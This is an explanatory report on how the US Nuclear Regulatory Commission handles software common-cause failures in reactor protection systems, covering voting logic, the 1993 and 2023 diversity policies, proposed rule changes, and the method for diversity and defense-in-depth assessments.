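# Nuclear rules on diversity and defense in depth against software common-cause failure

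## Redundancy, shared software and reactor shutdown

A nuclear power plant has automatic equipment that detects dangerous conditions, shuts the reactor down and starts emergency cooling. Designers build in redundancy by installing several channels of this equipment, each able to do the job, so that the plant stays protected if one fails. Older plants used analog circuits and relays for these channels, but newer and modernized plants use computers, often all running the same program, so a mistake in that program is present in every channel.

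A common-cause failure (CCF) is the failure of several channels or systems from one shared cause. Older documents use "common-mode failure" for much the same thing. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its counterparts abroad want evidence that a plant would survive such a failure of its software. Their rules rest on diversity and defense in depth. Diversity means doing the same or an equivalent job by means so different that one cause is unlikely to defeat both. Defense in depth means placing successive layers of protection between the reactor and the public. How much the rules should require, and at what cost, has long been disputed. Common-cause failure can also affect any other critical system that relies on several copies of one program or AI model.

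### From the sensor to the control rods

The protection system in Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor has four divisions, according to the NRC staff training text *Instrumentation and Control Systems*. Each division has its own sensors, wiring, cabinets, electronics and power source. Four separate sensors measure each variable that can trigger a reactor shutdown, such as coolant pressure, coolant flow or neutron flux (a measure of reactor power). A channel is the path that one measurement follows from the sensor to the point where the system counts votes.

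The computers in a division convert the sensor's signal to a number, process it and compare it with a setpoint. If the number lies beyond the setpoint, the channel goes into "partial trip", and the division sends that status to the other three over isolated data links. Each division therefore has the status of all four channels and does its own count. If two or more channels of the same variable are in partial trip, the division sends a trip signal to its own pair of circuit breakers. Once two divisions have opened their breakers, the coils that hold up the control rods lose power. The rods fall into the core by gravity and absorb neutrons, which stops the chain reaction. Engineers call this a reactor trip. A loss of electricity to the coils has the same result.

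A tripped reactor still needs cooling because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. Separate equipment, the engineered safety features actuation system, starts emergency core cooling, seals the containment building and performs similar functions. A separate volume of the NRC's *Instrumentation and Control Systems* describes how Mitsubishi's US-APWR does this in stages. The four trains, or divisions, of the reactor protection system send start signals to the actuation system, which takes another two-out-of-four vote. The result goes to a logic system that operates individual pumps, valves and switchgear. If the plant has lost outside power, the equipment connects its loads to the emergency generators in a fixed order to avoid overloading them. Losing power does not start the pumps, which need electricity and working electronics.

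### Why two votes out of four

Requiring two of four channels to vote for a trip keeps a single faulty sensor from shutting down the reactor unnecessarily or preventing a needed shutdown. If one vote were enough, any sensor that drifted out of range would trip the reactor, and if all four were required, any failed channel would block the trip. The two-out-of-four rule also lets technicians test a channel while the plant runs.

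*Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, describes a different arrangement in which four water-level switches form two pairs and a trip needs one signal from each pair. Two dead switches block that trip if they belong to the same pair. Under two-out-of-four logic, any two channels may be dead and the remaining two still trip the reactor.

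Designers follow the single-failure criterion, which requires that no single random fault keep the protection system from doing its job, even during maintenance. Operators of an AP1000 may bypass one channel, and the logic then reverts to two out of three, which can still tolerate a failure. According to the NRC text, they may not bypass a second channel.

The arrangement protects very well against random hardware faults, because the probabilities of independent failures multiply. Suppose that each channel fails independently on 1 demand in 1,000. The reactor fails to trip only if at least three channels fail on the same demand. There are four ways to choose the three, so the probability is about 4 × (1/1,000)³, or 4 in a billion.

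Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that strikes all four. Reliability engineers often handle this with the beta-factor model, in which beta is the shared fraction of failures. *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from the software company PTC, states that the model assumes a shared cause fails every component in the group. The probability of a shared failure is then 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 5 in 100,000. Independent failures add only about 3 in a billion. The system is about 12,500 times more likely to fail than the first calculation suggested, and a fifth or sixth channel would not help, because the shared cause would fail those too.

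Probability that the reactor does not trip on demand, if each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000:

| Failures with a shared cause | Four channels in service | One channel bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 in 1 billion | 3 in 1 million |
| 5% | 5 in 100,000 | 5.3 in 100,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Bypassing a channel raises the failure probability by a factor of 750 in the top row and hardly changes it in the middle row. Once a shared cause of failure exists, it determines that probability, and the number of channels hardly matters. This is why Preckshot, in *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems*, a 1994 report for the NRC, warned analysts not to multiply the failure probabilities of identical components.

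The bottom row shows the case of identical software. Wyman and Johnson (1997), in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, pointed out that redundant computers receive nearly the same inputs at nearly the same time, so they all execute a bug almost simultaneously. For such a defect the shared fraction approaches 100%, and four channels protect no better than one. The hardware in the same computers still fails mostly at random, so redundancy still protects against hardware failures. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, and there is no accepted way to calculate the true figure for a program's undiscovered errors.

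Common-cause failures also dominate estimates for actual plants. In a reliability study of reactors designed by Combustion Engineering, the NRC estimated that the protection system had about a 7-in-a-million chance of failing on demand, without credit for operators tripping the reactor by hand. Common-cause failures made up about 99% of that. Crediting the operators, with an assumed 1-in-100 chance that they fail, lowered the estimate by 13% to 78%, depending on the design. The reduction was much less than a hundredfold, presumably because a manual trip relies on some of the same equipment.

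The NRC's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System*, another study in the series, attributed almost half of the system's estimated unavailability to the two circuit cards, one in each of two trains, that drive the undervoltage trip. Both cards failed at one plant in 1989 while it was shut down. Maintenance work caused the failures, and staff found them before the plant returned to power.

### A defect and a trigger

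Software does not wear out as hardware does, so a program that fails after ten years of service may have contained the error since installation. Such an error is called a latent design defect, a mistake in requirements, software or hardware design that stays hidden until some condition, the trigger, sets it off. A CCF needs both a defect and a trigger. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (BTP 7-19, 2024), which agency staff use to review digital systems, lists certain events, unexpected external stresses and plant conditions as possible triggers. In this guide, "software" also includes firmware and logic for programmable chips.

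All four divisions fail together only if the trigger reaches all four. An accident does that almost by its nature, since every division measures the same reactor. It also produces combinations of pressure, temperature and flow that the program may never have processed in service. An accident, when the plant needs its protection system, is therefore a likely time for a hidden defect to cause a failure.

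Wyman and Johnson describe a case at the Turkey Point plant in Florida. A load sequencer, the device that connects emergency equipment to the diesel generators in a set order, used several redundant programmable controllers, each of which tested itself at intervals. If a real demand arrived during a self-test, the controller was meant to abandon the test and respond, but a bug prevented this. When the demand came, all the controllers were in self-test, and none resumed normal operation. Neither the bug nor the timing would have done any harm alone. Staff discovered the fault during a test, so it had no safety consequences.

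Testing finds most defects, but proving that none remain is very hard. Under BTP 7-19, reviewers may accept testing as sufficient proof only if it covers every combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every transition between modes of operation, over the full range of the sensors and somewhat beyond. A program that reads only four sensors, each with 4,096 possible values, has about 280 trillion combinations of inputs. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take almost 9,000 years, even without varying the order in which the values arrive. Exhaustive testing is feasible for a few very simple devices, but the NRC staff conclude that it is not feasible for most digital systems.

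Tests also miss errors in a program's requirements, because they check whether the program meets those requirements, not whether the requirements are right. Wyman and Johnson thought errors in requirements caused more trouble than coding errors. They also cite an NRC study of digital equipment in American plants between 1990 and 1993, in which software errors were among the main causes of failure, even though the systems had presumably passed their tests.

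### What a common-cause failure does

A CCF can stop the protection system from acting when the plant needs it. It can also make equipment act when nothing is wrong, which the NRC calls spurious operation. Under the NRC guide, analysts must assume that a loss of function coincides with an accident or a lesser disturbance. They treat spurious operation as an initiating event and need not assume an independent accident as well.

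A safety system that acts without cause is usually easier to notice than one that fails to act, because a pump starting or a valve closing shows up on the plant's instruments, but it is not always the less serious failure. BTP 7-19 gives the example of a defect that starts only one division of emergency cooling while the displays indicate that the whole system has started. Operators may take longer to recognize and correct this than a complete failure to start.

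A false trip at the South Texas plant, before the reactor's first startup, shows how voting can turn a software error into spurious action. The program that averaged coolant temperatures calculated 568°F for one channel when the true value was 530°F, and the channel voted to trip. Maintenance workers had already put another channel into the tripped state, so the reactor had the two votes out of four it needed to trip. This was not a full CCF, since by Wyman and Johnson's account only one channel miscalculated, and the error was on the safe side. They note that a similar error could as easily have been in the unsafe direction.

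A CCF also differs from a single failure that spreads, as when a power supply burns out and takes down the two controllers it feeds. Preckshot notes that a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE 379) counts identifiable cascades of this kind as part of the single failure. A latent design defect can instead make every division fail at the same moment because each contains the same defect. Separate rooms, separate power and isolated links stop a cascade, but they don't protect against a design error present in every division. Preckshot calls physical and electrical independence "the beginning, not the end" of the concern.

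The NRC expects single failures to happen during a plant's life, so the formal design analysis must cover them. It classes a common-cause failure from a latent design defect as a beyond-design-basis event, one too unlikely for full treatment in that conservative analysis. License applicants must still analyze such a failure, but they may use best-estimate methods, which replace deliberately pessimistic assumptions with realistic ones.

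### What changed with software

Concern about common-mode failures predates computer-based protection systems. In early 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for them. Preckshot nevertheless held that analog protection systems had no potential for common-mode failure, because one could usually assume that any such failure would come from a slow process such as corrosion or premature wear.

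Older equipment also had common-cause failures, and Wyman and Johnson list several. At the Salem plant, the trip mechanism in the reactor's breakers lacked lubrication, and eventually none of the breakers would open on low voltage. At a boiling-water reactor, 76 of 185 supposedly independent control rods failed to insert fully.

Redundant hardware tends to give more warning of a shared weakness than redundant software does. Relays and breakers of one type leave the factory slightly different, sit in different cabinets and get different use, so a shared weakness tends to appear in one unit after another. This gives plant staff a chance to find the pattern before the last unit fails. Copies of a program have no such variation. Good quality control can even make matters worse, because it ensures that every item has the same flaw.

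All four divisions of the AP1000 process trip variables identically. They also exchange data, as do many other digital systems in a modern plant. Electrical isolation does not stop a computer from failing when it receives data its program cannot handle, or when data it is waiting for never arrives. Faults can therefore spread through shared networks, controllers and display stations in ways they could not between separate analog cabinets, and the NRC staff warn that such links make the consequences of a CCF harder to identify.

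Digital equipment also lets designers combine functions that used to run on separate hardware. Defense in depth relies on four layers of instruments, or echelons: the control system that runs the reactor in normal operation, the reactor trip system, the engineered safety features actuation system, and the displays and controls that let operators intervene. Each layer is supposed to keep working when another fails. Preckshot observed that a defect in one small routine can make a whole computer fail by corrupting other data or software, so functions that share a computer may fail together.

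Westinghouse used different makes of computer platform for protection and normal control in the AP1000. Mitsubishi used the same platform for both in the US-APWR, so a single error in that platform could in principle reach every echelon of defense. Mitsubishi therefore added an analog, hardwired backup in case a common-cause failure disables all functions of the safety and control computers at once.

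## What the NRC requires and with what legal force

Mitsubishi's analog backup meets a demand for diversity that no NRC regulation spells out. The regulations require designers to guard against common-cause failures but leave the means largely open. The demand comes from a policy that the Commission, the panel that heads the NRC, set in 1993 and relaxed in 2023. NRC staff apply the policy through review guidance such as BTP 7-19.

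### The design criteria of 1971

Two years after it asked reactor makers to look for common-mode failures, the Atomic Energy Commission issued the General Design Criteria, a set of basic requirements for reactors. They form Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), so they have the force of law.

The introduction to the criteria states that the list is incomplete and names other matters that applicants must consider. One is the possibility of "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" in the systems that protect the reactor and control its power. This describes a common-cause failure without using the term. The introduction sets no test for whether an applicant has done enough.

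Criterion 22 goes further by requiring designers to ensure that the effects of natural phenomena, normal operation, maintenance, testing and accidents on redundant channels do not defeat the protection function, or to show that the design is acceptable "on some other defined basis". Designers must also use techniques such as diversity of function, component design or operating principle "to the extent practical".

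The criterion does not mention software, but its wording seems to cover a latent defect that accident conditions trigger in every channel. It requires diversity but leaves the amount to judgment, so an applicant can argue that a second, different system is impractical. Criterion 26, which covers control of the nuclear reaction itself, has no such qualification. It requires two independent systems "of different design principles", one of them using control rods.

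The criteria do not require owners of older plants to keep adding protection. According to NRC guidance, every licensed plant already has sufficient features against common-cause failures of the equipment it was designed with. New equipment or technology may create a need for more, so the question of adding protection usually arises when an owner replaces analog cabinets with computers or a company designs a new reactor.

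A separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.55a(h), makes certain industry standards compulsory. Protection systems in plants with construction permits from 1971 to May 1999 must meet IEEE 279 or its successor, IEEE 603-1991. Later applicants must meet IEEE 603-1991. Both standards set requirements for automatic protection, manual controls and displays, but the 1991 standard has no clause devoted to common-cause failure.

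### The Commission's 1993 policy

The NRC began to receive applications with digital protection equipment in the 1970s, and by 1991 its staff were describing the regulatory problems to the commissioners. In April 1993 the staff sent the Commission SECY-93-087, which proposed a way to handle common-mode failures. The prefix "SECY" marks staff papers to the Commission. That July the Commission approved part of the proposal and rejected part in a staff requirements memorandum (SRM), which records its decisions and instructions to the staff.

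The resulting policy has four points, which NRC staff reproduced in slides for a 2022 public meeting. An applicant must assess the defense in depth and diversity of the proposed system, now called a D3 assessment. For each event in the plant's accident analysis, the applicant assumes a common-mode failure and shows that the design still has adequate diversity. If the failure could disable a safety function, a diverse means must perform that function or an adequate substitute. The control room must also have independent, diverse displays and controls for the most important safety functions.

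The NRC required a diverse means if a failure could disable a safety function, regardless of how likely the failure was or how much risk it would add.

The NRC slides list existing equipment and manual action by operators among the accepted ways to mitigate a failure, so "diverse means" did not always mean a new backup system. Applicants could also remove the vulnerability through a very simple design or diversity inside the digital system, limit the failure's effects through design measures, or calculate that the consequences were acceptable. The NRC approved digital systems under this policy for several operating plants, including Oconee and Diablo Canyon, and for new designs such as the AP1000 and NuScale.

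The Commission relaxed the staff's proposal in several respects. It accepted realistic analysis, and it reduced detailed instructions about the control-room equipment, such as that the controls be hardwired, to general guidance to be applied case by case.

The Commission also said that it had removed the requirement that displays and controls be safety-grade, meaning built and qualified to the NRC's strictest standards. But the memorandum's fourth point still contains the words "safety grade". The 2022 slides omit those words from their summary, consistent with the Commission's explanation.

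### Why a software failure is "beyond design basis"

The Commission's reason for accepting realistic analysis was that common-mode failures are beyond-design-basis events, and so very unlikely.

No calculation supports that judgment for software. BTP 7-19 states that traditional design analysis cannot predict the likelihood of these failures. The staff can still analyze the effects by assuming that the software has failed and working out what happens to the plant.

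The practical difference is large because realistic assumptions usually leave more margin and more time for operators to act, which makes it easier to show that existing equipment or manual action can cope.

The backup may also belong to a non-safety system if that system is good enough to do the job under the conditions of the event. The Commission expressly based its allowance for realistic analysis on the beyond-design-basis classification, but it took this one from the staff's discussion of the diverse means and extended it to the control-room equipment. Together, the two allowances let an applicant rely on equipment that the plant already uses for normal operation, if the same defect is unlikely to disable it.

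### What changed in 2023

The 1993 policy lasted three decades with little change. In 2009 the staff reaffirmed it in response to an industry paper that proposed using risk information to eliminate diverse actuation systems. In 2016, while deciding on a staff proposal to adopt the 2009 edition of IEEE 603, the Commission asked for a plan to modernize the rules on digital equipment, including the policy on common-cause failure. The staff decided in 2018 that the four points remained sound but adopted principles for applying them more flexibly, such as allowing a lighter assessment for less important systems.

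In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022), then the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the Commission to expand its policy. He argued that digital design processes, guidance on risk-informed decisions and the checks on probabilistic risk assessments had all matured. A probabilistic risk assessment is a model that estimates how often accidents would occur and how severe they would be. The existing policy did not allow the use of such a model to decide whether the most important systems needed a diverse automatic backup.

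The Commission approved the request, with edits, on May 25, 2023 (NRC, *SRM-SECY-22-0076*, 2023). Veil, who directed the NRC's reactor office, then issued the new text to its staff in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023). The table compares the new text's four points with those of 1993.

| Subject | 1993 | 2023 | What the change permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Assess the proposed digital system's defense in depth and diversity | Assess the whole facility with the new system in it, in proportion to the system's risk significance | Less work for less important systems, and credit for defenses elsewhere in the plant |
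| Method | Best-estimate analysis of each failure for each event in the accident analysis | Best-estimate analysis, a risk-informed approach, or both | A case based on risk, instead of a demonstration for every event |
| Diverse means | Compulsory if a failure could disable a safety function | Compulsory only if the failure is risk significant and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate | No diverse means for some safety functions |
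| Control-room displays and controls | Independent and diverse equipment for critical safety functions | The same for "risk-informed critical safety functions", or a different approach if the design is commensurately safe | Other arrangements for manual control and monitoring |

The third row contains the central change. The 1993 wording required a diverse means if, for example, a defect could stop all four divisions from starting emergency cooling. The policy now does not require one if the applicant shows that the failure would add too little risk to matter.

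If the failure does matter, the applicant may still rely on other design techniques or on measures that prevent or mitigate it, but must prove that these are adequate. The greater the risk, the stronger the proof must be. A diverse means is required only if the applicant cannot prove that the alternatives are adequate.

Dorman wrote that there was not enough experience to quantify the probability of a digital common-cause failure with confidence. For the most important systems, the staff would therefore not approve a numerical argument that a design technique had made the failure less likely. Instead, the staff expected to assume a deliberately high, "bounding" probability and calculate how much the plant's risk would rise. The result depends mainly on how much the plant relies on the function and what else could replace it.

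The new policy adds other approaches but still allows the one from 1993. The parts of the 1993 memorandum that the Commission did not change also remain in force. Veil cites, as an example, the direction that diverse displays and manual controls need not be hardwired.

The final policy is more flexible about the control room than Dorman's draft. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, had asked for a risk-informed version of the fourth point. Dorman thought this impractical, because the point mostly clarified existing regulations and because operators would need diverse controls to act by hand if the digital system failed. He suggested that applicants with good reasons could seek individual exemptions. The final text limits the point to "risk-informed" critical safety functions and allows a different approach if the design is comparably safe.

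### Regulation, policy and guidance

An applicant who cannot or does not want to comply with a regulation needs formal permission from the NRC, which may grant an exemption. For the standards in 10 CFR 50.55a, the NRC may authorize an alternative if the applicant shows that the alternative provides acceptable quality and safety, or if compliance would cause hardship without a compensating gain in either.

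The Commission's policy is not a regulation, but it still has considerable force. Veil's memorandum is addressed to NRC staff, who review applicants' designs against it. Dorman's paper specified that standard design certifications, which approve a reactor design for use at many sites, must meet the four points. Deviations in other applications would need approval from the Commission itself.

Staff guidance has less legal force. BTP 7-19 is part of the Standard Review Plan, the manual that staff use to review applications, and the NRC states that compliance with the plan is not required. Applicants must still identify where their designs differ from its acceptance criteria and explain how their alternatives satisfy the regulations. In practice, following the guidance is more predictable, because applicants who depart from it have more to prove. The staff issued the current version, Revision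 9, in May 2024 to match the 2023 policy.

This arrangement let the diversity requirement change substantially without any amendment to the regulations. Criterion 22 required diversity "to the extent practical" both before and after 2023, but the Commission changed what its staff would accept as sufficient.

### The proposal to adopt IEEE 603-2018

In December 2025 the NRC proposed adding a direct requirement on common-cause failure to its regulations. *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) would add the 2018 edition of IEEE 603 to 10 CFR 50.55a. Clause 5.16, new in that edition, covers common-cause failures from every source, not only software.

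Only the first sentence of the clause would be binding. It requires the design and development of a safety system to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat the system's function. The NRC would treat the rest of the clause, which describes methods for doing this, as guidance. The staff consider those methods acceptable in suitable circumstances but incomplete, because they lack the flexibility that the Commission approved in 2023.

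"Address" is a broad verb, so an applicant could satisfy the sentence with a diverse backup or with a sound argument that other measures are enough. The proposal would therefore give the duty to deal with common-cause failure a clearer legal basis without making diversity compulsory. The 2023 policy and BTP 7-19 would still supply the detail.

Applications for new permits, licenses and design certifications filed after the rule took effect would have to meet the 2018 standard. Existing plants could keep their present standards or voluntarily adopt the new one when they change equipment. For that reason the NRC does not regard the proposal as a backfit, its term for a new requirement imposed on a plant it has already approved.

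It is uncertain whether the rule has become final. The comment period ended on February 17, 2026, and no notice of a final rule is evident. The NRC's *Effective Dates for Sections of Title 10* (2026), last updated on August 27, lists several changes to Part 50 that year but does not give their subjects. The agency published one of them on April 24, effective May 26. That timing fits the 30-day delay planned for the IEEE rule, but it would also fit many other rules.

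### The July 2026 licensing proposal

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, directs the NRC to overhaul its regulations. The resulting revision is under way and is much larger than the IEEE proposal, which is separate because work on it began before the order. On July 1, 2026, the NRC (2026) announced a package covering almost every stage of a plant's life, from design approval to decommissioning.

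The summary of major provisions in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* does not mention common-cause failure or announce any change to the 2023 policy, but four of the provisions could affect how the NRC applies that policy.

The proposal would add definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" to the regulations. An accompanying draft guide, DG-1454, would set "determinate and data-backed thresholds" for sorting events into categories and describe a graded assessment for each. The order calls for thresholds that focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". If the thresholds are event frequencies, software failures will be hard to categorize, because the staff do not trust any estimate of how often they occur. The summary does not specify which category they would fall into.

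Applicants could also depart from the General Design Criteria, including Criterion 22, without an exemption, but Criterion 22 already allows "some other defined basis" and requires diversity only as far as practical. A wider right to propose alternatives to 10 CFR 50.55a would make little difference to the IEEE requirements, because applicants can already propose alternatives to those.

The proposal's provision most relevant to digital upgrades concerns 10 CFR 50.59, which defines the changes a plant owner may make without prior NRC approval. Among other conditions, a change must not cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of equipment malfunctions. The proposal would let owners use quantitative risk results to show this. An owner replacing a protection system would then face the difficulty Dorman described of credibly quantifying the risk of a software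 common-cause failure.

The package was still a proposal in October 2026, when the agency finalized a different rule on reusing test data from government reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes the agency calling that rule "the first major change to NRC reactor regulations" after the order.

The NRC is also revising its guidance on section 50.59. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), an AI-assisted news report on the official notice, describes a draft published for comment in November. The draft would delete language that some readers thought barred owners from using that section to replace the reactor protection system or the engineered safety features actuation system with digital equipment. The NRC called this reading a "mistaken impression".

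An owner who met the conditions of section 50.59 could make such a replacement without prior NRC approval, so NRC staff would not review the common-cause failure analysis before installation. The regulations would still apply to the plant. The draft also clarifies that the qualitative assessment in the existing guidance, which owners use to judge whether a digital change is sufficiently unlikely to fail, is meant to address software common-cause failure.

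## How a diversity and defense-in-depth assessment is done

An applicant who needs NRC approval for digital protection equipment submits a D3 assessment. The applicant ranks the system by its importance to safety, divides the design into blocks and assumes that identical blocks fail together. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, the applicant then works out whether the remaining equipment could cope. NRC staff check the result against BTP 7-19. Reactor engineers review the accident calculations, and instrumentation engineers judge whether any backup is independent.

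### Ranking the system

The rank is one of three categories that the NRC staff define by whether the equipment is safety-related and whether it performs a safety-significant function. The NRC calls equipment safety-related if it must work in the accidents the plant is designed to withstand. A function is safety-significant if its loss could seriously weaken defense in depth, reduce safety margins or raise risk.

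| Category | Equipment | Typical features | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High safety significance | Safety-related, and performs safety-significant functions | Starts or completes actions essential in an accident | Detailed D3 assessment in every case |
| Lower safety significance | Safety-related without safety-significant functions, or the reverse | Supports a safety function indirectly, or can change reactor power | A qualitative argument that failure is unlikely may be enough |
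| Lowest safety significance | Neither safety-related nor safety-significant | No direct effect on reactor power or on the barriers that hold radioactive material | No detailed assessment if a failure analysis shows that the plant can cope |

The reactor trip system belongs in the high category because some conditions require an immediate response. The NRC staff contrast it with a chiller that cools the control room. The chiller is safety-related because people and equipment there need a tolerable temperature and humidity. But if it fails, operators can use procedures or other means to control the temperature, and can shut the plant down if necessary. The chiller therefore fits the middle category, and its assessment can be less rigorous.

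Equipment that an owner relies on to meet diversity requirements also falls into the middle category, so a diverse backup can get a lighter analysis than the system it backs up.

To skip the detailed assessment for minor equipment, an applicant must analyze what happens if that equipment fails, including if it operates when it should not. The failure must not impair a safety function or put the plant in a condition that operators cannot reasonably handle. The equipment must also have no connection to more important equipment.

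An interconnected system takes the category of its most significant part. If a plant put the chiller's controller on the same network as the reactor trip computers, the applicant would have to assess the controller by the methods for reactor trip. Similarly, if a trip signal can reach the final device only through control equipment, everything on that path belongs in the high category.

### Dividing the design into blocks

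The rest of the method comes from NUREG-0493, a March 1979 NRC assessment of the integrated protection system in RESAR-414, a Westinghouse design. The staff realized that imagining and analyzing every common-mode failure would take an impossible amount of work, so they asked instead whether the design's main layers of instruments were separate and diverse enough to keep any such failure from having unacceptable consequences.

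Analysts applied the same approach to four more designs between 1991 and 1993, including General Electric's ABWR and Westinghouse's AP-600. Preckshot then rewrote the 1979 document as a general method, NUREG/CR-6303, which BTP 7-19 still lists as guidance.

The analyst begins by redrawing the protection system as connected blocks. A block is the smallest part of the system whose internal failures, including software errors, can credibly be assumed to stay inside it. Typical blocks are a computer, a local network or a programmable controller. The analyst does not need to know how a block fails, only how its outputs might affect the rest of the system.

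Physical separation and electrical isolation contain physical faults, but logical faults can still spread through data links. Preckshot's tests for containing them include the following:

- The blocks share no memory.
- Data flows in one direction only, without an exchange of acknowledgments.
- The software checks the data it receives from other systems and keeps working when the network fails.

Circuit cards that share a data bus almost always count as a single block, because they can interfere with each other through the bus. Preckshot is also skeptical of claims that an operating system keeps two programs on one computer separate, since that separation is only as reliable as the operating system.

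Next, the analyst uses the six kinds of diversity described in the next section to decide which blocks are identical. Preckshot's sample analyses treat two blocks as independent if they differ significantly in the parameters they sense, their timing and their logic. For example, if each of four divisions has one computer that checks coolant pressure and another that checks neutron flux, the four pressure computers count as identical. The pressure and flux computers may count as diverse even if they use identical hardware, because they process different inputs with different programs.

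The analyst then assumes that all identical blocks in every division fail in the most harmful credible way. A block that must send a signal to trip the reactor sends none, while one that trips the reactor by dropping its signal keeps sending it. Watchdog timers, which are meant to detect a stalled computer, keep receiving their normal reset. Self-diagnostic software detects only the malfunctions its designers anticipated.

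These assumptions remove much of the protection that a fail-safe design offers. The control rods drop if a computer stops running, but not if it keeps running and wrongly indicates that conditions are normal. The blocks need not fail at the same instant, as long as all of them fail before staff notice and repair the fault.

### Tracing the failure through the echelons

The analyst assumes that all other blocks work correctly and respond to whatever signals they receive, right or wrong, then follows those signals through the four echelons: control, reactor trip, safety features actuation, and monitoring and indication. In one of Preckshot's examples, a pressurized-water reactor whose protection system consists of many similar computers, the outcome depends heavily on which set of blocks fails.

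| Identical blocks that fail in every division | What the plant loses | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Trip Enable computers | Automatic trips from the individual reactor trip computers | Global automatic trip and manual trip |
| Global Trip computers | Every automatic reactor trip | Manual trip |
| Safety features actuation computers | Automatic start of emergency equipment | Manual start |
| Programmable controllers that operate the emergency equipment | Automatic and manual start of all of it | Nothing that starts it through these controllers |

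The last row is the most serious because the operators' switches feed into the same controllers as the automatic signals. A manual control is a useful backup only if it connects downstream of the equipment that might fail.

The analyst also looks for failures that affect several echelons at once. If the control system and the reactor trip system share a sensor, a false reading can make the control system upset the reactor and also hide the upset from the trip system. Accident conditions can also distort the instruments that should detect the accident, so the method calls for measuring enough different signals to detect it another way. As a general check, interconnections should leave at least two of the four echelons unimpaired.

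Normal control equipment can back up the protection system. It handles most disturbances before the protection system needs to act and may limit an accident if that system fails. Two published assessments reached different conclusions about whether to rely on it.

KEPCO & KHNP's *CCF Coping Analysis for the APR1400* (2013) covers a Korean reactor design for which the two state-owned utilities sought NRC certification. They assumed that every safety function running on the common safety platform is lost, but that most of the control systems still work because they use another platform. One display system that is not safety-related also runs on the safety platform, so it is exposed to the same failure.

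Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Defense-in-Depth and Diversity Coping Analysis* (2013) covers the US-APWR reactor. Because the reactor's protection and control systems share a platform, Mitsubishi assumed that one failure would disable both. It relied on the separate diverse actuation system to trip the reactor and turbine and to start emergency feedwater and safety injection, which pumps cooling water into the reactor.

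### Combining the failure with each accident

Chapter 15 of a plant's safety analysis report describes the events, typically 20 or 30, that the plant must withstand. Some are anticipated operational occurrences, such as the loss of outside power, which engineers expect at least once in a plant's life. Others are postulated accidents, such as a large pipe break, which engineers do not expect but analyze because they could release radioactive material.

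The analyst takes one event at a time and assumes that the common-cause failure is already present but undetected when the event starts. The analyst then lists the actions needed to control the event. A sudden loss of generator load requires at most a reactor trip, while a large break inside the containment also requires emergency cooling. For each action, the analyst checks whether some other signal, system or operator would still start it.

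Analysts often cannot answer that from existing accident calculations, because the simulated reactor trips promptly and the simulation ends before a second signal would appear. They may need to rerun the simulation without the usual trip.

Preckshot recommends recording the results in one chart per event, with a column for each failed set of blocks and rows for plant measurements and protective actions. One sample chart covers the accidental closure of all the main steam valves at a boiling-water reactor. Depending on which blocks have failed, the reactor still trips on valve closure, high neutron flux or high vessel pressure. A zero in the row for an action means that nothing diverse starts it.

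Such charts usually show many apparent gaps at first. In a sample summary for a pressurized-water reactor, each of the 22 rows of events has at least one gap. Preckshot took the sample from an unfinished analysis and warned against drawing conclusions from it about the final design, because some gaps result from poor design information and designers correct others.

KEPCO and KHNP first used engineering judgment to decide which events the plant could clearly handle, and then simulated the others. Their tables give starting conditions for eight simulations, including a steam line break, a stuck coolant pump and the ejection of a control rod. The companies started the simulations from normal operating conditions, assumed that outside power was available and did not add an unrelated single failure. These are the best-estimate assumptions that the Commission allowed in 1993. BTP 7-19 also accepts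 the more conservative assumptions of ordinary design analysis.

### What counts as an acceptable result

For an applicant who argues that the plant can tolerate the consequences of a common-cause failure, Revision 9 of BTP 7-19 sets these limits:

| Event that coincides with the common-cause failure | Radiation release | Primary coolant pressure boundary | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipated operational occurrence | No more than 10% of the applicable dose guideline values | No loss of integrity | No separate limit |
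| Postulated accident | No more than the applicable dose guideline values | No violation of integrity | No violation of integrity |

The primary coolant pressure boundary consists of the reactor vessel, pipes and other parts that hold the cooling water under pressure. For new designs, 10 CFR 52.47 sets one guideline value at 25 rem (0.25 sieverts) for a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area over any two hours. More common events have a stricter limit of 10 percent of that value, or 2.5 rem, because people near the plant could face them more than once.

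The limits for a common-cause failure have barely changed since Preckshot listed them in 1994. They are looser than the limits for the plant's ordinary design. Criterion 26, for example, requires the reactivity control system to keep the fuel within specified limits during anticipated occurrences. The limits for a common-cause failure do not mention the fuel, so fuel damage matters only through its effect on the radiation released and the state of the barriers.

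KEPCO and KHNP concluded that the APR1400 met the limits for every event they analyzed. The NRC lists a later version of their analysis, dated February 2017.

### Equipment that acts without cause

Analysts treat spurious operation as an initiating event, so they check whether the plant can cope with it starting from normal operation. They combine only loss of function with each event in turn, because a system that fails to act does no harm until the plant needs it.

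The distinction makes the work manageable, but a false action may still not show up during commissioning. It may require a particular combination of signals that might first occur years after installation.

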